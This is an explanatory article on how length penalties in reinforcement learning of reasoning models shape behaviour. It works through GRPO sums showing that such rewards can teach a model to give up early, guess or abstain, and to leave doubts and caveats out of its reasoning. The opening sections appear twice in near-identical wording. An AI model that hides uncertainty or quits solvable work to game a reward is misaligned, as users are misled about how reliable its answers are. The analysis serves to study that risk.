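# Length-shaped rewards and the incentive to give up early or hide uncertainty

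## How reasoning models are trained and why their length is charged

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score often depends on length as well as correctness, so a short correct answer scores higher than a long one. This is called a length-shaped reward, and its usual purpose is to make the model cheaper to run. It can do this by cutting unnecessary working, but it can also teach the model to stop work on problems it could have solved, to guess when it should admit that it cannot answer, or to leave signs of doubt out of its working. Running costs fall in all of these cases, so they are a poor guide on their own to what the training did.

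The model's working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes an example in which the model writes "Wait, wait" partway through an equation with nested square roots and starts the algebra again. Developers measure the length of a trace in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the length of a token as about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens as part of the answer but bills them as output, so a one-line reply can cost as much as several thousand words.

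### Rewards from checked answers

Reinforcement learning requires a score, and the easiest way to get a reliable one is to use problems whose answers a program can check. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 report, DeepSeek used mathematics problems, where a rule compares the final answer with the correct one, and programming problems, where the submitted code has to pass a set of tests. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning inside the proper tags. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of this stage because it had seen models learn to score well on them without doing the task.

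During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. The extra length evidently helped the model answer more problems correctly, so a developer who later penalizes length is discouraging behavior that had been useful.

### One step of group-relative training

The algorithm behind R1 is group-relative training, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It judges each response against other responses to the same problem. Suppose the model answers one problem four times, twice correctly and twice not, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too. Each response then receives an advantage:

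advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

This comes to +1 for the two right responses and −1 for the two wrong ones. The algorithm gives every token in a response the same number, so a useful deduction and a redundant re-check get equal credit if they are in the same correct response. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens of the right responses more likely in their context and those of the wrong responses less likely, with limits on how much one step can change the model.

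Some later versions leave out the division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the mean and stops there, which turns +1 and −1 into +0.5 and −0.5. The difference matters more when right answers are rare:

| Right answers out of four | Advantage with division (right / wrong) | Advantage without division (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
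| 2 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 3 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 4 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

In the first and last rows, every answer in the group earns the same reward. *MGE-PO* (2026) notes that such a group produces no advantage, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails. A length term, the part of the reward that depends on length, breaks these ties. Four right answers of different lengths now earn different rewards, and so do four wrong ones unless the developer exempts them.

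Training can also favour some lengths without a length term. The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its own token count, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token response receives a tenth of the correction it would in a 1,000-token one. *Know When to Stop* (2026), a paper on reducing overthinking, calls this a bias that dilutes the penalty for long wrong traces, and credits a variant named Dr. GRPO with correcting it. Collecting responses as they finish can instead favour short answers, because short responses arrive first and are overrepresented in the early batches. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it can discard some of them to keep the model from settling on overly short answers. A change in length after training therefore doesn't prove that the length term caused it. Isolating the term's effect requires a control run with the same training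 but no length term.

### Why developers charge for length

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names the number of output tokens as a key factor in what a model costs to serve. Longer traces also take longer to produce, because a model generates its tokens one after another. DeepSeek gave both reasons for V3.2, saying it tightened the token constraints in training "to mitigate deployment costs and latency". It knew that this lowered scores, since V3.2-Speciale, a sister model trained with a reduced length penalty, scored higher and used more tokens. Customers face the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, recommends heavier reasoning only where tests show a gain that justifies the extra delay and expense.

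Length can also reduce accuracy. DeepSeek found that in tasks with software tools, V3.2 often rechecked its own work so much that it exceeded its 128,000-token context limit, which hurt its results.

That re-verification is an example of overthinking, which means spending tokens that do not improve the answer. An early study, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), shows a response from QwQ-32B-Preview that contains 13 solutions to a single problem, and finds that models tended to produce more solutions per problem on the easier test sets. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, gives long reasoning on simple problems as the reason for its length penalty, and shows similar reward curves with and without the penalty.

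In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a typical trace is waste in six open models. They cut each trace at successive points, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and found the earliest cut at which accuracy was highest. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 percentage points lower than at the peak. I doubt that stopping early could achieve these full gains in practice, because the peak is visible only in hindsight, and choosing the best of many noisy measurements probably exaggerates the later decline.

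## How reasoning models are trained and why their length is charged

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score depends on length as well as correctness, so the shorter of two correct answers scores higher. This is called a length-shaped reward, and its usual purpose is to make the model cheaper to run. It can do this by cutting unnecessary working, but it can also teach the model to stop work on problems it could have solved, to guess when it should admit that it cannot answer, or to leave signs of doubt out of its working. All of these changes lower the cost of running the model, so a lower cost alone doesn't show which of them the training produced.

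The model's working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a sample in which the model writes "Wait, wait" partway through an equation with nested square roots and starts the algebra again. Developers measure the length of a trace in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 English words. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though it does not show them in the answer, so a one-line reply can cost as much as several thousand words.

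### Rewards from checked answers

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each response, and that score is reliable and easy to compute when a program can check the answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the R1 report, DeepSeek used mathematics problems with known results, checking the final answer by rule, and programming problems, running the submitted code against a set of tests. A second reward, weighted equally, went to responses that put the reasoning inside the proper tags. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use trained models as judges at this stage because it had observed that models can find ways to score well with such judges without doing the task.

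During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew steadily longer, although no reward was based on length. Longer responses evidently produced more correct answers, so a developer who penalizes length is discouraging behavior that had helped during training.

### One step of group-relative training

The algorithm behind R1 is group-relative training, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It judges each response against other responses to the same problem. Suppose the model answers one problem four times, twice correctly and twice not, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too. Each response then receives an advantage:

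advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

This comes to +1 for the two right responses and −1 for the two wrong ones. The algorithm gives every token in a response that response's number, so a useful deduction and a pointless re-check get equal credit if they are in the same correct response. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens of the right responses more likely in their context and those of the wrong responses less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one step.

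Some later versions leave out the division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean, which turns +1 and −1 into +0.5 and −0.5. The two versions compare as follows:

| Right answers out of four | Advantage with division (right / wrong) | Advantage without division (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 2 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 3 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
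| 4 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

*MGE-PO* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards produces no advantage. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail. A length term, the part of the reward that depends on length, breaks these ties. Four right answers of different lengths then earn different rewards, and so do four wrong ones unless the developer exempts them.

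Training can also favour some lengths without any length term. The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its token count, so each token of a wrong 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the correction it would get in a 1,000-token one. *Know When to Stop* (2026), a paper on reducing overthinking, says this bias dilutes the penalty for long wrong traces and credits a variant named Dr. GRPO with correcting it. Collecting responses as they finish can instead favour short answers, because short responses arrive first and are overrepresented in early batches. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its system can discard some of them to keep the model from settling on overly short answers. A change in length after training therefore doesn't prove that the length term caused it, and isolating the term's effect requires a control run of the same training without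 it.

### Why developers charge for length

The first reason to penalize length is cost. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names the number of output tokens as a key determinant of serving cost. A model also produces its tokens one after another, so a longer trace means a longer wait. DeepSeek tightened the token constraints in training V3.2 "to mitigate deployment costs and latency". V3.2 scored lower than V3.2-Speciale, a sister model that was trained with a reduced length penalty and somewhat different data and used more tokens. Customers face the same trade-off between performance and token use, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, recommends heavier reasoning only where tests show a gain that justifies the extra delay and expense.

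Long outputs can also reduce accuracy. DeepSeek found that V3.2, when using software tools, often rechecked its own work so much that it exceeded its 128,000-token context window, which hurt its results.

That re-verification is an instance of overthinking, which means spending tokens that do not improve the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), an early study, shows a response from the model QwQ-32B-Preview that contains 13 separate solutions, and found that models tended to produce more solutions per response on the easier test sets. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a model for scientific work, explains that a length penalty was added because the model reasoned at length on simple problems, and shows similar reward curves with and without the penalty.

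Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how much of a typical reasoning trace is wasted in six open models. They cut each trace at successive points, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and found the earliest cut at which accuracy was highest. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 percentage points lower than at the peak. Developers can't simply stop each trace at its peak, because the peak is visible only in hindsight. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements also probably exaggerates the later decline. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, counted only the tokens after the model first reached its final answer, which still made up 41–52% of reasoning tokens across five models.

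### A penalty in training and a budget in use

A length term changes the model's weights during training, so the resulting behavior carries over to every later use. A token budget set at the time of use limits a single request and doesn't change the weights. In OpenAI's interface, this limit is called max_output_tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *adaptive thinking* describes two controls: max_tokens, a hard cap on reasoning and answer together, and effort, which guides the amount of reasoning but doesn't guarantee a specific number of tokens.

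Limiting the output of a finished model is easy to confuse with training a model to write less, because researchers discuss both as ways of controlling length. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews under one heading s1, which imposes a token budget on a finished model, and ThinkPrune, which lowers the token limit step by step during reinforcement learning. Zhu and Li's survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), more usefully separates methods that need training from methods that do not.

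Someone judging a model can tell when a response has hit a cap because it breaks off, sometimes before any answer appears. The user can then raise the cap and try again. It is harder to tell when a model has learned to stop early, because it finishes with an ordinary-looking answer. Raising the cap doesn't help in that case, since the response ends well below it.

The line blurs in two places. The first is a cap during training. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and then doubled the limit, after which accuracy and length both jumped. A response that runs out of room before its answer cannot earn the reward for a right one, so a training cap acts as a length penalty that applies all at once at the limit. The second is the effort setting. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained each of that model's reasoning modes with its own length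 penalty. For V4.1-Flash, it also put a number from 1 to 100 in the instructions and penalised each token more heavily at lower numbers. Customers now choose among 50, 75 and 100, which are named low, high and max. They choose the setting when they use the model, but a training penalty produced the behaviour it selects. Raising the number from 25 to 100 lifted average accuracy on eight hard reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with roughly two and a half times the output. At the lower setting, the model may have lost those nine points by giving up on problems early or by skipping checks, and the average score doesn't show which.

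### Four behaviours at stake

Checking by hand whether 2,047 is prime, for example, means dividing it by each prime up to 45. The primes from 2 to 19 all leave a remainder, but 23 goes in exactly 89 times, so 2,047 is not prime.

*Persistence* is continuing to work while further work still raises the chance of a right answer. A model that has found no factor after dividing by 19 persists if it goes on to 23. If it stops at 19 and answers "prime", it has given up, because a few more divisions would have been well worth it to the user.

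*Abstention* means declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for missing information. For example, if a user asks whether the number in an attached file is prime but attaches no file, the model should ask for the number.

*Hedging* is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "2,047 is probably prime, but I have only tried divisors up to 19." In fact 2,047 is not prime, but the hedge helps the reader judge how far to trust the claim. Hedges are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right.

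*Cutting reasoning short* means leaving out steps or checks that the answer depends on, or doubts that bear on it. For example, if a model is asked whether 2,039 is prime, divides it by 3 and 7, and then answers "prime", an automatic checker will give it full marks. The answer is correct, but those two divisions don't establish it.

Most of this does not affect the score when a checker only compares final answers. A model that answers "prime" for 2,047 gets a zero whether or not it hedged. The request for a missing file also gets a zero, unless the developer has added credit for asking.

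### Why a shorter trace is not in itself a fault

After a trace finds the factor 23, trying 29, 31 and 37 and multiplying the result back twice makes it longer without improving the answer. Sometimes stopping earlier also avoids errors. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked answers as the token budget grew and found that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This began at 2,000 tokens on the easiest problems and at 8,000 on the hardest. The harm was modest, with one model's accuracy falling by 0.9 percentage points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens.

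A long trace does not demonstrate persistence either. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models switched approach more often, and used more tokens, in their wrong responses to hard mathematics problems than in their right ones. The models were abandoning promising approaches too early, several times in one response, even though their token counts made them look diligent.

Single traces are also noisy. When Guan and colleagues compared pairs of traces from the same model on the same question, the share of tokens after the accuracy peak differed by 20 percentage points on average.

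How shortening a trace affects accuracy depends on which tokens are cut. Min and colleagues compared several ways of ending traces early on the same 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 58.0% accuracy over five benchmarks with full traces. Dynasor, a method that stops when trial answers agree and look certain, cut tokens by 36.6% and lowered accuracy to 45.9%. The method Min and colleagues developed also waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself. It cut tokens by 35.6%, and accuracy was 60.2%. Two of the five benchmarks are small, and on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the gap between the two methods is about 5 points rather than 14. These results come from stopping the model early during use, not from training it to write less, but they show that two cuts of nearly equal size can differ in whether they remove reasoning the model needs.

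## Working out what a length reward pays for

Before training a model, a developer can estimate what a length-shaped reward will encourage by listing the things the model could do on a problem and working out the average reward for each. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the option with the highest average reward. If that option is stopping early, the model will tend to learn to stop early.

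Suppose a model can either answer a problem after 1,000 tokens, with a 0.20 probability of being right, or keep working and answer after 9,000, with a 0.35 probability. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.20 for stopping early and 0.35 for persisting, so training without a length term favours persistence. For a real problem, a developer can estimate these probabilities with the trace-cutting method that Guan and colleagues used.

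### A charge on every response

The simplest length term subtracts a fixed price per token:

reward = correctness − λ × length

Correctness is 1 or 0, length is in tokens, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. At λ = 0.00002, the expected reward is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 for stopping and 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.17 for persisting, so stopping is now slightly better.

Giving up earns more reward than persisting once λ exceeds the gain in solve rate divided by the extra tokens, which is 0.15 / 8,000 = 0.00001875. The reciprocal of λ is the number of tokens the reward treats as equal in value to one right answer. When λ is 0.00002, that number is 50,000, but persisting uses about 53,000 tokens for each additional right answer. Stopping is sensible if a right answer is worth 20,000 tokens to the user, but if it is worth 100,000, this reward teaches the model to give up when it should continue. When there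 are many possible stopping points, the developer should compare all of them, not just the next one, because the solve rate may stay flat for thousands of tokens and then jump.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind, equal to a constant times the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. It also penalizes wrong answers, on the grounds that a model should not waste tokens on a problem it cannot solve. But the reward does not distinguish a problem the model cannot solve from one it has not solved yet. In the example, 65% of the persisting responses end up wrong, and each loses 0.18 for persisting.

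Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested the same form with a constant of 0.3 and a maximum of 8,192 tokens, which gives λ ≈ 0.000037, nearly twice the value in the example. At that λ, 8,000 extra tokens have to raise the solve rate by 29 percentage points to offset the length penalty.

A larger length penalty creates another problem. At λ = 0.000125, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns the same reward as a right answer of 9,000 tokens. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes near-equal rewards for short wrong answers and long right ones as the weakness of applying a length reward to all answers, and applies its own only to correct ones.

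### A charge on correct responses only

Restricting the charge to correct responses changes the formula to:

reward = correctness × (1 − λ × length)

With the same length penalty of λ = 0.00002, stopping earns 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196 and persisting earns 0.35 × 0.82 = 0.287. Persisting earns more because failed attempts are no longer penalized for length. Stopping earns more only once λ passes about 0.00005, 2.7 times the earlier break-even value.

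The gap between the two forms widens on harder problems. Suppose the solve rates are 0.02 and 0.035, a tenth of those in the example. If the penalty applies to every response, the break-even λ also falls to a tenth, because the extra 8,000 tokens now raise the solve rate by only 1.5 percentage points. If it applies only to correct responses, the break-even λ stays the same, because it depends on the ratio between the solve rates, which is still 1.75. On hard problems, the same λ can therefore favor the shorter response under the first form but not under the second.

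Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge correct responses by relative length:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

Both the mean and the standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same problem. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the deduction never exceeds α. Since α is below 1, a correct response of any length gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

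In the example, suppose half of the model's responses stop at 1,000 tokens and half persist. The correct responses then average about 6,100 tokens, and the sigmoid is 0.21 for the short ones and 0.68 for the long ones. With α = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.179 for stopping and 0.231 for persisting. Whatever the lengths, the reward for a correct answer stays between 1 − α and 1, so persisting always has the higher expected reward if it multiplies the solve rate by more than 1 / (1 − α). For the example's ratio of 1.75, this holds for any α below 0.43.

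One drawback of standardising length is that the pressure to shorten does not ease as traces get shorter. If a model's correct answers fall equally often at two lengths, the shorter ones get 0.46α more reward than the longer ones, whether the lengths are 1,000 and 9,000 tokens or 1,000 and 1,100.

### Ranges, cut-offs and targets

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi k1.5 with a term that places each response between the shortest and the longest in its group:

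s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest response gets s = 0.5 and the longest gets s = −0.5. A right answer receives s as its length term, while a wrong answer receives s only if s is negative, and 0 otherwise. The developer multiplies the length term by a weight, w, and adds it to the reward for correctness. If all the responses have the same length, the length term is zero.

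The separate rule for wrong answers stops the model from getting a bonus for a quick guess that fails, but it still penalizes long wrong answers. In a group that contains both of the example's lengths, the reward is 0.20 + 0.1w for stopping and 0.35 − 0.5w for persisting, so stopping gets the higher reward when w is above 0.25. If long wrong answers were exempt from the penalty, that threshold would rise to about 0.55.

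*ERR+* (2026) keeps this rule for wrong answers but replaces the straight-line scale with a bounded curve applied to standardised lengths. On the straight-line scale, a single outlier can push the other scores close together. For example, if the lengths are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 32,000 tokens, the first three get 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44.

A hard cut-off gives a reward of 0 to any response that does not finish within the limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, stopping earns 0.20 and persisting earns 0. Length below the limit does not affect the reward, so the cut-off does not discourage wasted tokens on easy problems.

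*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an over-length response −1, below an ordinary wrong answer. This discourages even attempts that would probably have finished within the limit. Suppose a longer attempt is right within the limit 35% of the time, wrong within it 35% of the time, and overruns the other 30%. If overruns score 0, the attempt earns 0.35 on average, which is more than stopping would earn. Scoring overruns −1 lowers that average to 0.05, which is less than stopping would earn.

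Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the prompt set the length. Each training problem came with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, and the reward was:

reward = correctness − α × |target − length|

The paper sets α to 0.0003 and applies the penalty to right and wrong answers alike. Missing the target by 500 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.15, as much as the whole gain from persisting in the example. As a result, the model is rewarded for following the length instruction almost regardless of the problem. It should stop if the target is 1,000 tokens and continue if the target is 9,000, even if it finished the problem long before.

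Their second version treats the target as a maximum:

reward = correctness × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the maximum length earns only 0.5. With the same α, it must be about 1,670 tokens shorter than the maximum to earn the full 1. If the user allows 9,000 tokens, persisting earns 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 and stopping earns 0.20, so the reward favours stopping even though the longer attempt fits. The user would have to allow about 9,240 tokens before persisting earned more than stopping.

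| Reward | Stop at 1,000 | Persist to 9,000 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.20 | 0.35 | Persisting |
| Charge on every response, λ = 0.00002 | 0.18 | 0.17 | Stopping |
| Charge on correct responses, λ = 0.00002 | 0.196 | 0.287 | Persisting |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.231 | Persisting |
| Kimi k1.5, w = 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.20 | Stopping |
| Cut-off at 8,000 | 0.20 | 0 | Stopping |
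| L1, target of 1,000 | 0.20 | −2.05 | Stopping |
| L1, maximum of 9,000 | 0.20 | 0.175 | Stopping |

### When errors cost something and the model may abstain

So far a wrong answer has earned 0, the same as no answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Now let a wrong answer cost 0.3, and let the model abstain after 200 tokens for a score of 0. Guessing at 1,000 tokens earns 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.80 = −0.04, and persisting earns 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.155. Adding the length charge gives:

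| Cost of an error | Length charge (λ = 0.00002) | Guess at 1,000 | Persist to 9,000 | Abstain at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0 |
| 0 | Every response | **0.18** | 0.17 | −0.004 |
| 0.3 | None | −0.04 | **0.155** | 0 |
| 0.3 | Every response | −0.06 | −0.025 | **−0.004** |
| 0.3 | Correct responses only | −0.044 | **0.092** | 0 |

The same length penalty on every response leads a model to guess when errors carry no penalty and to abstain when they carry a penalty of 0.3. A developer cannot predict which will happen from the length term alone.

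Penalising errors makes each avoided error worth 1.3 instead of 1, so persisting beats guessing in the fourth row, but abstaining scores higher than both. Without a length penalty, an attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 23%. With a penalty of 0.00002 per token, a 9,000-token attempt needs a 37% chance, and the example's 35% falls just short. The model would have attempted the same problem without the length penalty, even though its abstention may look like honesty about the limits of its knowledge.

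When a question refers to a missing file, a guess and a request for the file both score 0 if answers are marked only right or wrong. If every response is also penalised for length, a one-word guess scores higher than a request for the file because it is shorter.

### What group-relative training does to the sums

These averages predict the direction of training if the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can change that direction.

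When a length penalty applies only to correct responses, a group in which every response is wrong still has identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from it. At a solve rate of 5%, this happens in 66% of groups of eight. The penalty therefore can't directly teach the model to give up on problems like these. If the model does give up on them, it must be generalising from problems it can solve, where it learned to finish quickly.

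A length penalty applied to every response has its full effect when all the responses in a group are wrong. Suppose four wrong responses have lengths of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens. With a penalty of λ = 0.00002 per token, their rewards are −0.02, −0.06, −0.10 and −0.18. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52, about as large as those that separate right from wrong answers in a mixed group. Making λ a hundred times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

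Both forms of the length penalty give the same four numbers when all the responses are right. So even if a developer makes the length term tiny to protect accuracy, the model still gets full pressure to shorten its responses on every problem it always solves. Shortening does the least harm on those problems, but the habits it teaches may carry over to others.

How much this matters depends on how many groups are unanimous. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the chance that a group is unanimous as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the solve rate and G is the group size. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they put it at 44% for groups of eight. With division and a length penalty on every response, each of these groups whose responses differ in length trains the model to write shorter responses.

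Division can even reverse the result of the stopping calculation. For example, a group of two might contain one response that stops at 1,000 tokens and one that continues to 9,000. The response with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1. If every response receives a small length penalty, the long one gets the higher reward only when it is right and the short one is wrong, which has a probability of 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28. However small λ is, the short one gets the higher reward the other 72% of the time, mostly because both are wrong and it is shorter. If only correct responses are penalized, two wrong answers tie, and the long response gets the higher reward 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the short one.

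Larger groups reduce the effect on moderately hard problems. In a group of eight with four responses at each length, all eight are wrong 7% of the time. With the harder problem's solve rates of 0.02 and 0.035, all eight are wrong 80% of the time, and length determines nearly everything the model learns from that problem.

Lee and colleagues make a related argument about pairs of wrong answers. They prove that the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the length penalty, and zero if the penalty applies only to correct answers. The problem is that the advantages do not shrink as the difference in length becomes trivial. They also claim that the advantages grow without limit as the two lengths converge, but this cannot be right, because standardised values in a group of size G never exceed √(G − 1), or about 3.9 in the groups of 16 that they trained with.

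The usual remedy is to leave out the division. Arora and Zanette, for example, only subtract the average reward of the other responses in the group. The four advantages above then range from −0.12 to +0.09, and they shrink as λ shrinks.

Bay and Yearick show that under right-or-wrong scoring, the division makes the size of the whole update proportional to the standard deviation. Other things being equal, a group with seven right answers out of eight therefore moves the model about two-thirds as far as an evenly split one, compared with 44% as far without the division. Some accounts exaggerate this effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes nearly unanimous groups as the ones to which the formula gives most weight. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalisation of a one-billion-parameter model in four ways and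 found final accuracies within four percentage points of one another after 80 steps. These accuracy comparisons offer little reassurance about a run with a length term, because the division can also magnify that term.

#### Right answers with negative advantages

A length term can also reduce a correct answer's reward to below its group's average. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six responses, of which three are correct, at 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. With a length penalty on correct responses, these three get rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the wrong ones get 0. The group's mean reward is 0.255, so the advantage of the 4,000-token answer falls from 1 to −0.17, and training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct.

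*Think Twice* (2026), a report on the model Metis-1.6, works out when a right answer gets a negative advantage under a simpler rule. Right answers up to the median length of the group's right answers earn 1, and longer ones earn 0.5. If half of the right answers fall on each side of the median, their average reward is 0.75, so the mean reward for the whole group is 0.75 times the share of answers that are right. Once that share passes two-thirds, the mean is above 0.5, and every right answer longer than the median gets a negative advantage. The report fixes this by raising negative advantages for right answers to zero.

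Li and colleagues call negative advantages of this kind the root cause of the accuracy lost under length penalties, which seems too strong. Subtracting a group's mean lowers every reward in the group by the same amount, so it can't change which behaviour has the higher average reward. In their example, the wrong answers get a much lower advantage, about −0.77. In the stopping example with a penalty on correct responses, some long correct answers may fall below the mean, but training still favours persisting because its average reward is higher. The danger is that a model pushed away from a sound derivation also learns to avoid the steps in it, which a harder problem may need.

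#### The two faults in Think Dense, Not Long

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two faults in a fixed charge on correct responses. They call one the dilution of the length baseline. When a fraction q of the group is right, and the right answers average M tokens, the advantage of a right answer before any division is:

(1 − q) − λ × (length − q × M)

The formula compares the answer's length with q × M, because wrong answers count as zeros in the average. A fair comparison would use M, the average length of right answers. If two responses out of eight are right and M is 5,000 tokens, the baseline is only 1,250 tokens. A right answer of exactly average length then loses 0.075, as if it were 3,750 tokens too long.

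This weakens the contrast between right and wrong answers. It does not affect the comparison between two right answers, since the same baseline applies to both. On average, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 1 − λM, so the gap is smallest on the problems that need the most work. It is 0.90 here and would be 0.40 if right answers took 30,000 tokens.

Peng and colleagues call the other fault difficulty-penalty mismatch. If the length penalty is small enough that long solutions to hard problems remain worthwhile, it barely reduces the waste on easy ones. Raising it enough to shorten solutions to easy problems discourages reasoning that the hard ones need. Their method compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another and reduces the penalty as the group's solve rate falls.

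#### Averaging over a response's length

The original GRPO formula averages over length, which dilutes the correction for long wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, points out that this averaging also gives short right answers a larger upward push per token, which favours brevity when the model is right.

A length charge does not necessarily cancel this. Take a group of four with a right and a wrong answer at each of the example's two lengths, and charge every response at λ = 0.00002:

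| Response | Advantage | Advantage per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1.15 | +1.15 |
| Right, 9,000 tokens | +0.83 | +0.09 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | −1.15 | −0.13 |

The length penalty gives the long wrong answer the lowest reward of the four, but after averaging, each of its tokens gets less than a sixth of the correction that a token in the short wrong answer gets. A model trained this way could learn to keep its correct answers short while its wrong answers stay long, despite the length penalty.

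Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length. The paper also found the averaging in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not include it, so developers need to check the code as well as the published method. Anyone who corrects the averaging while adding a length term should make the same correction in the control run.

### Why voiced doubt earns nothing

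If a model writes "wait, that can't be right" and then uses 500 tokens on a check, the length penalty at λ = 0.00002 lowers its reward by 0.01. The check still raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point.

Other expressions of doubt don't change the answer. A model that has tried only some of the possible divisors might write "2,039 is prime, though I have not tried 41 or 43." The caveat is useful to the reader, but it doesn't affect the result of a checker that compares final answers. With a length term, the caveat's 15 or so tokens lower the reward by 0.0003 and nothing offsets that, so the reward is highest for the same answer without the caveat.

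The amount is tiny, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. If four responses are right and identical except that two contain the caveat, the two without it get +1 and the two with it get −1. Real responses differ by hundreds or thousands of tokens for other reasons, which mostly hides the effect of one caveat in a single group. But the effect is in the same direction each time, and training repeats the comparison over many thousands of groups.

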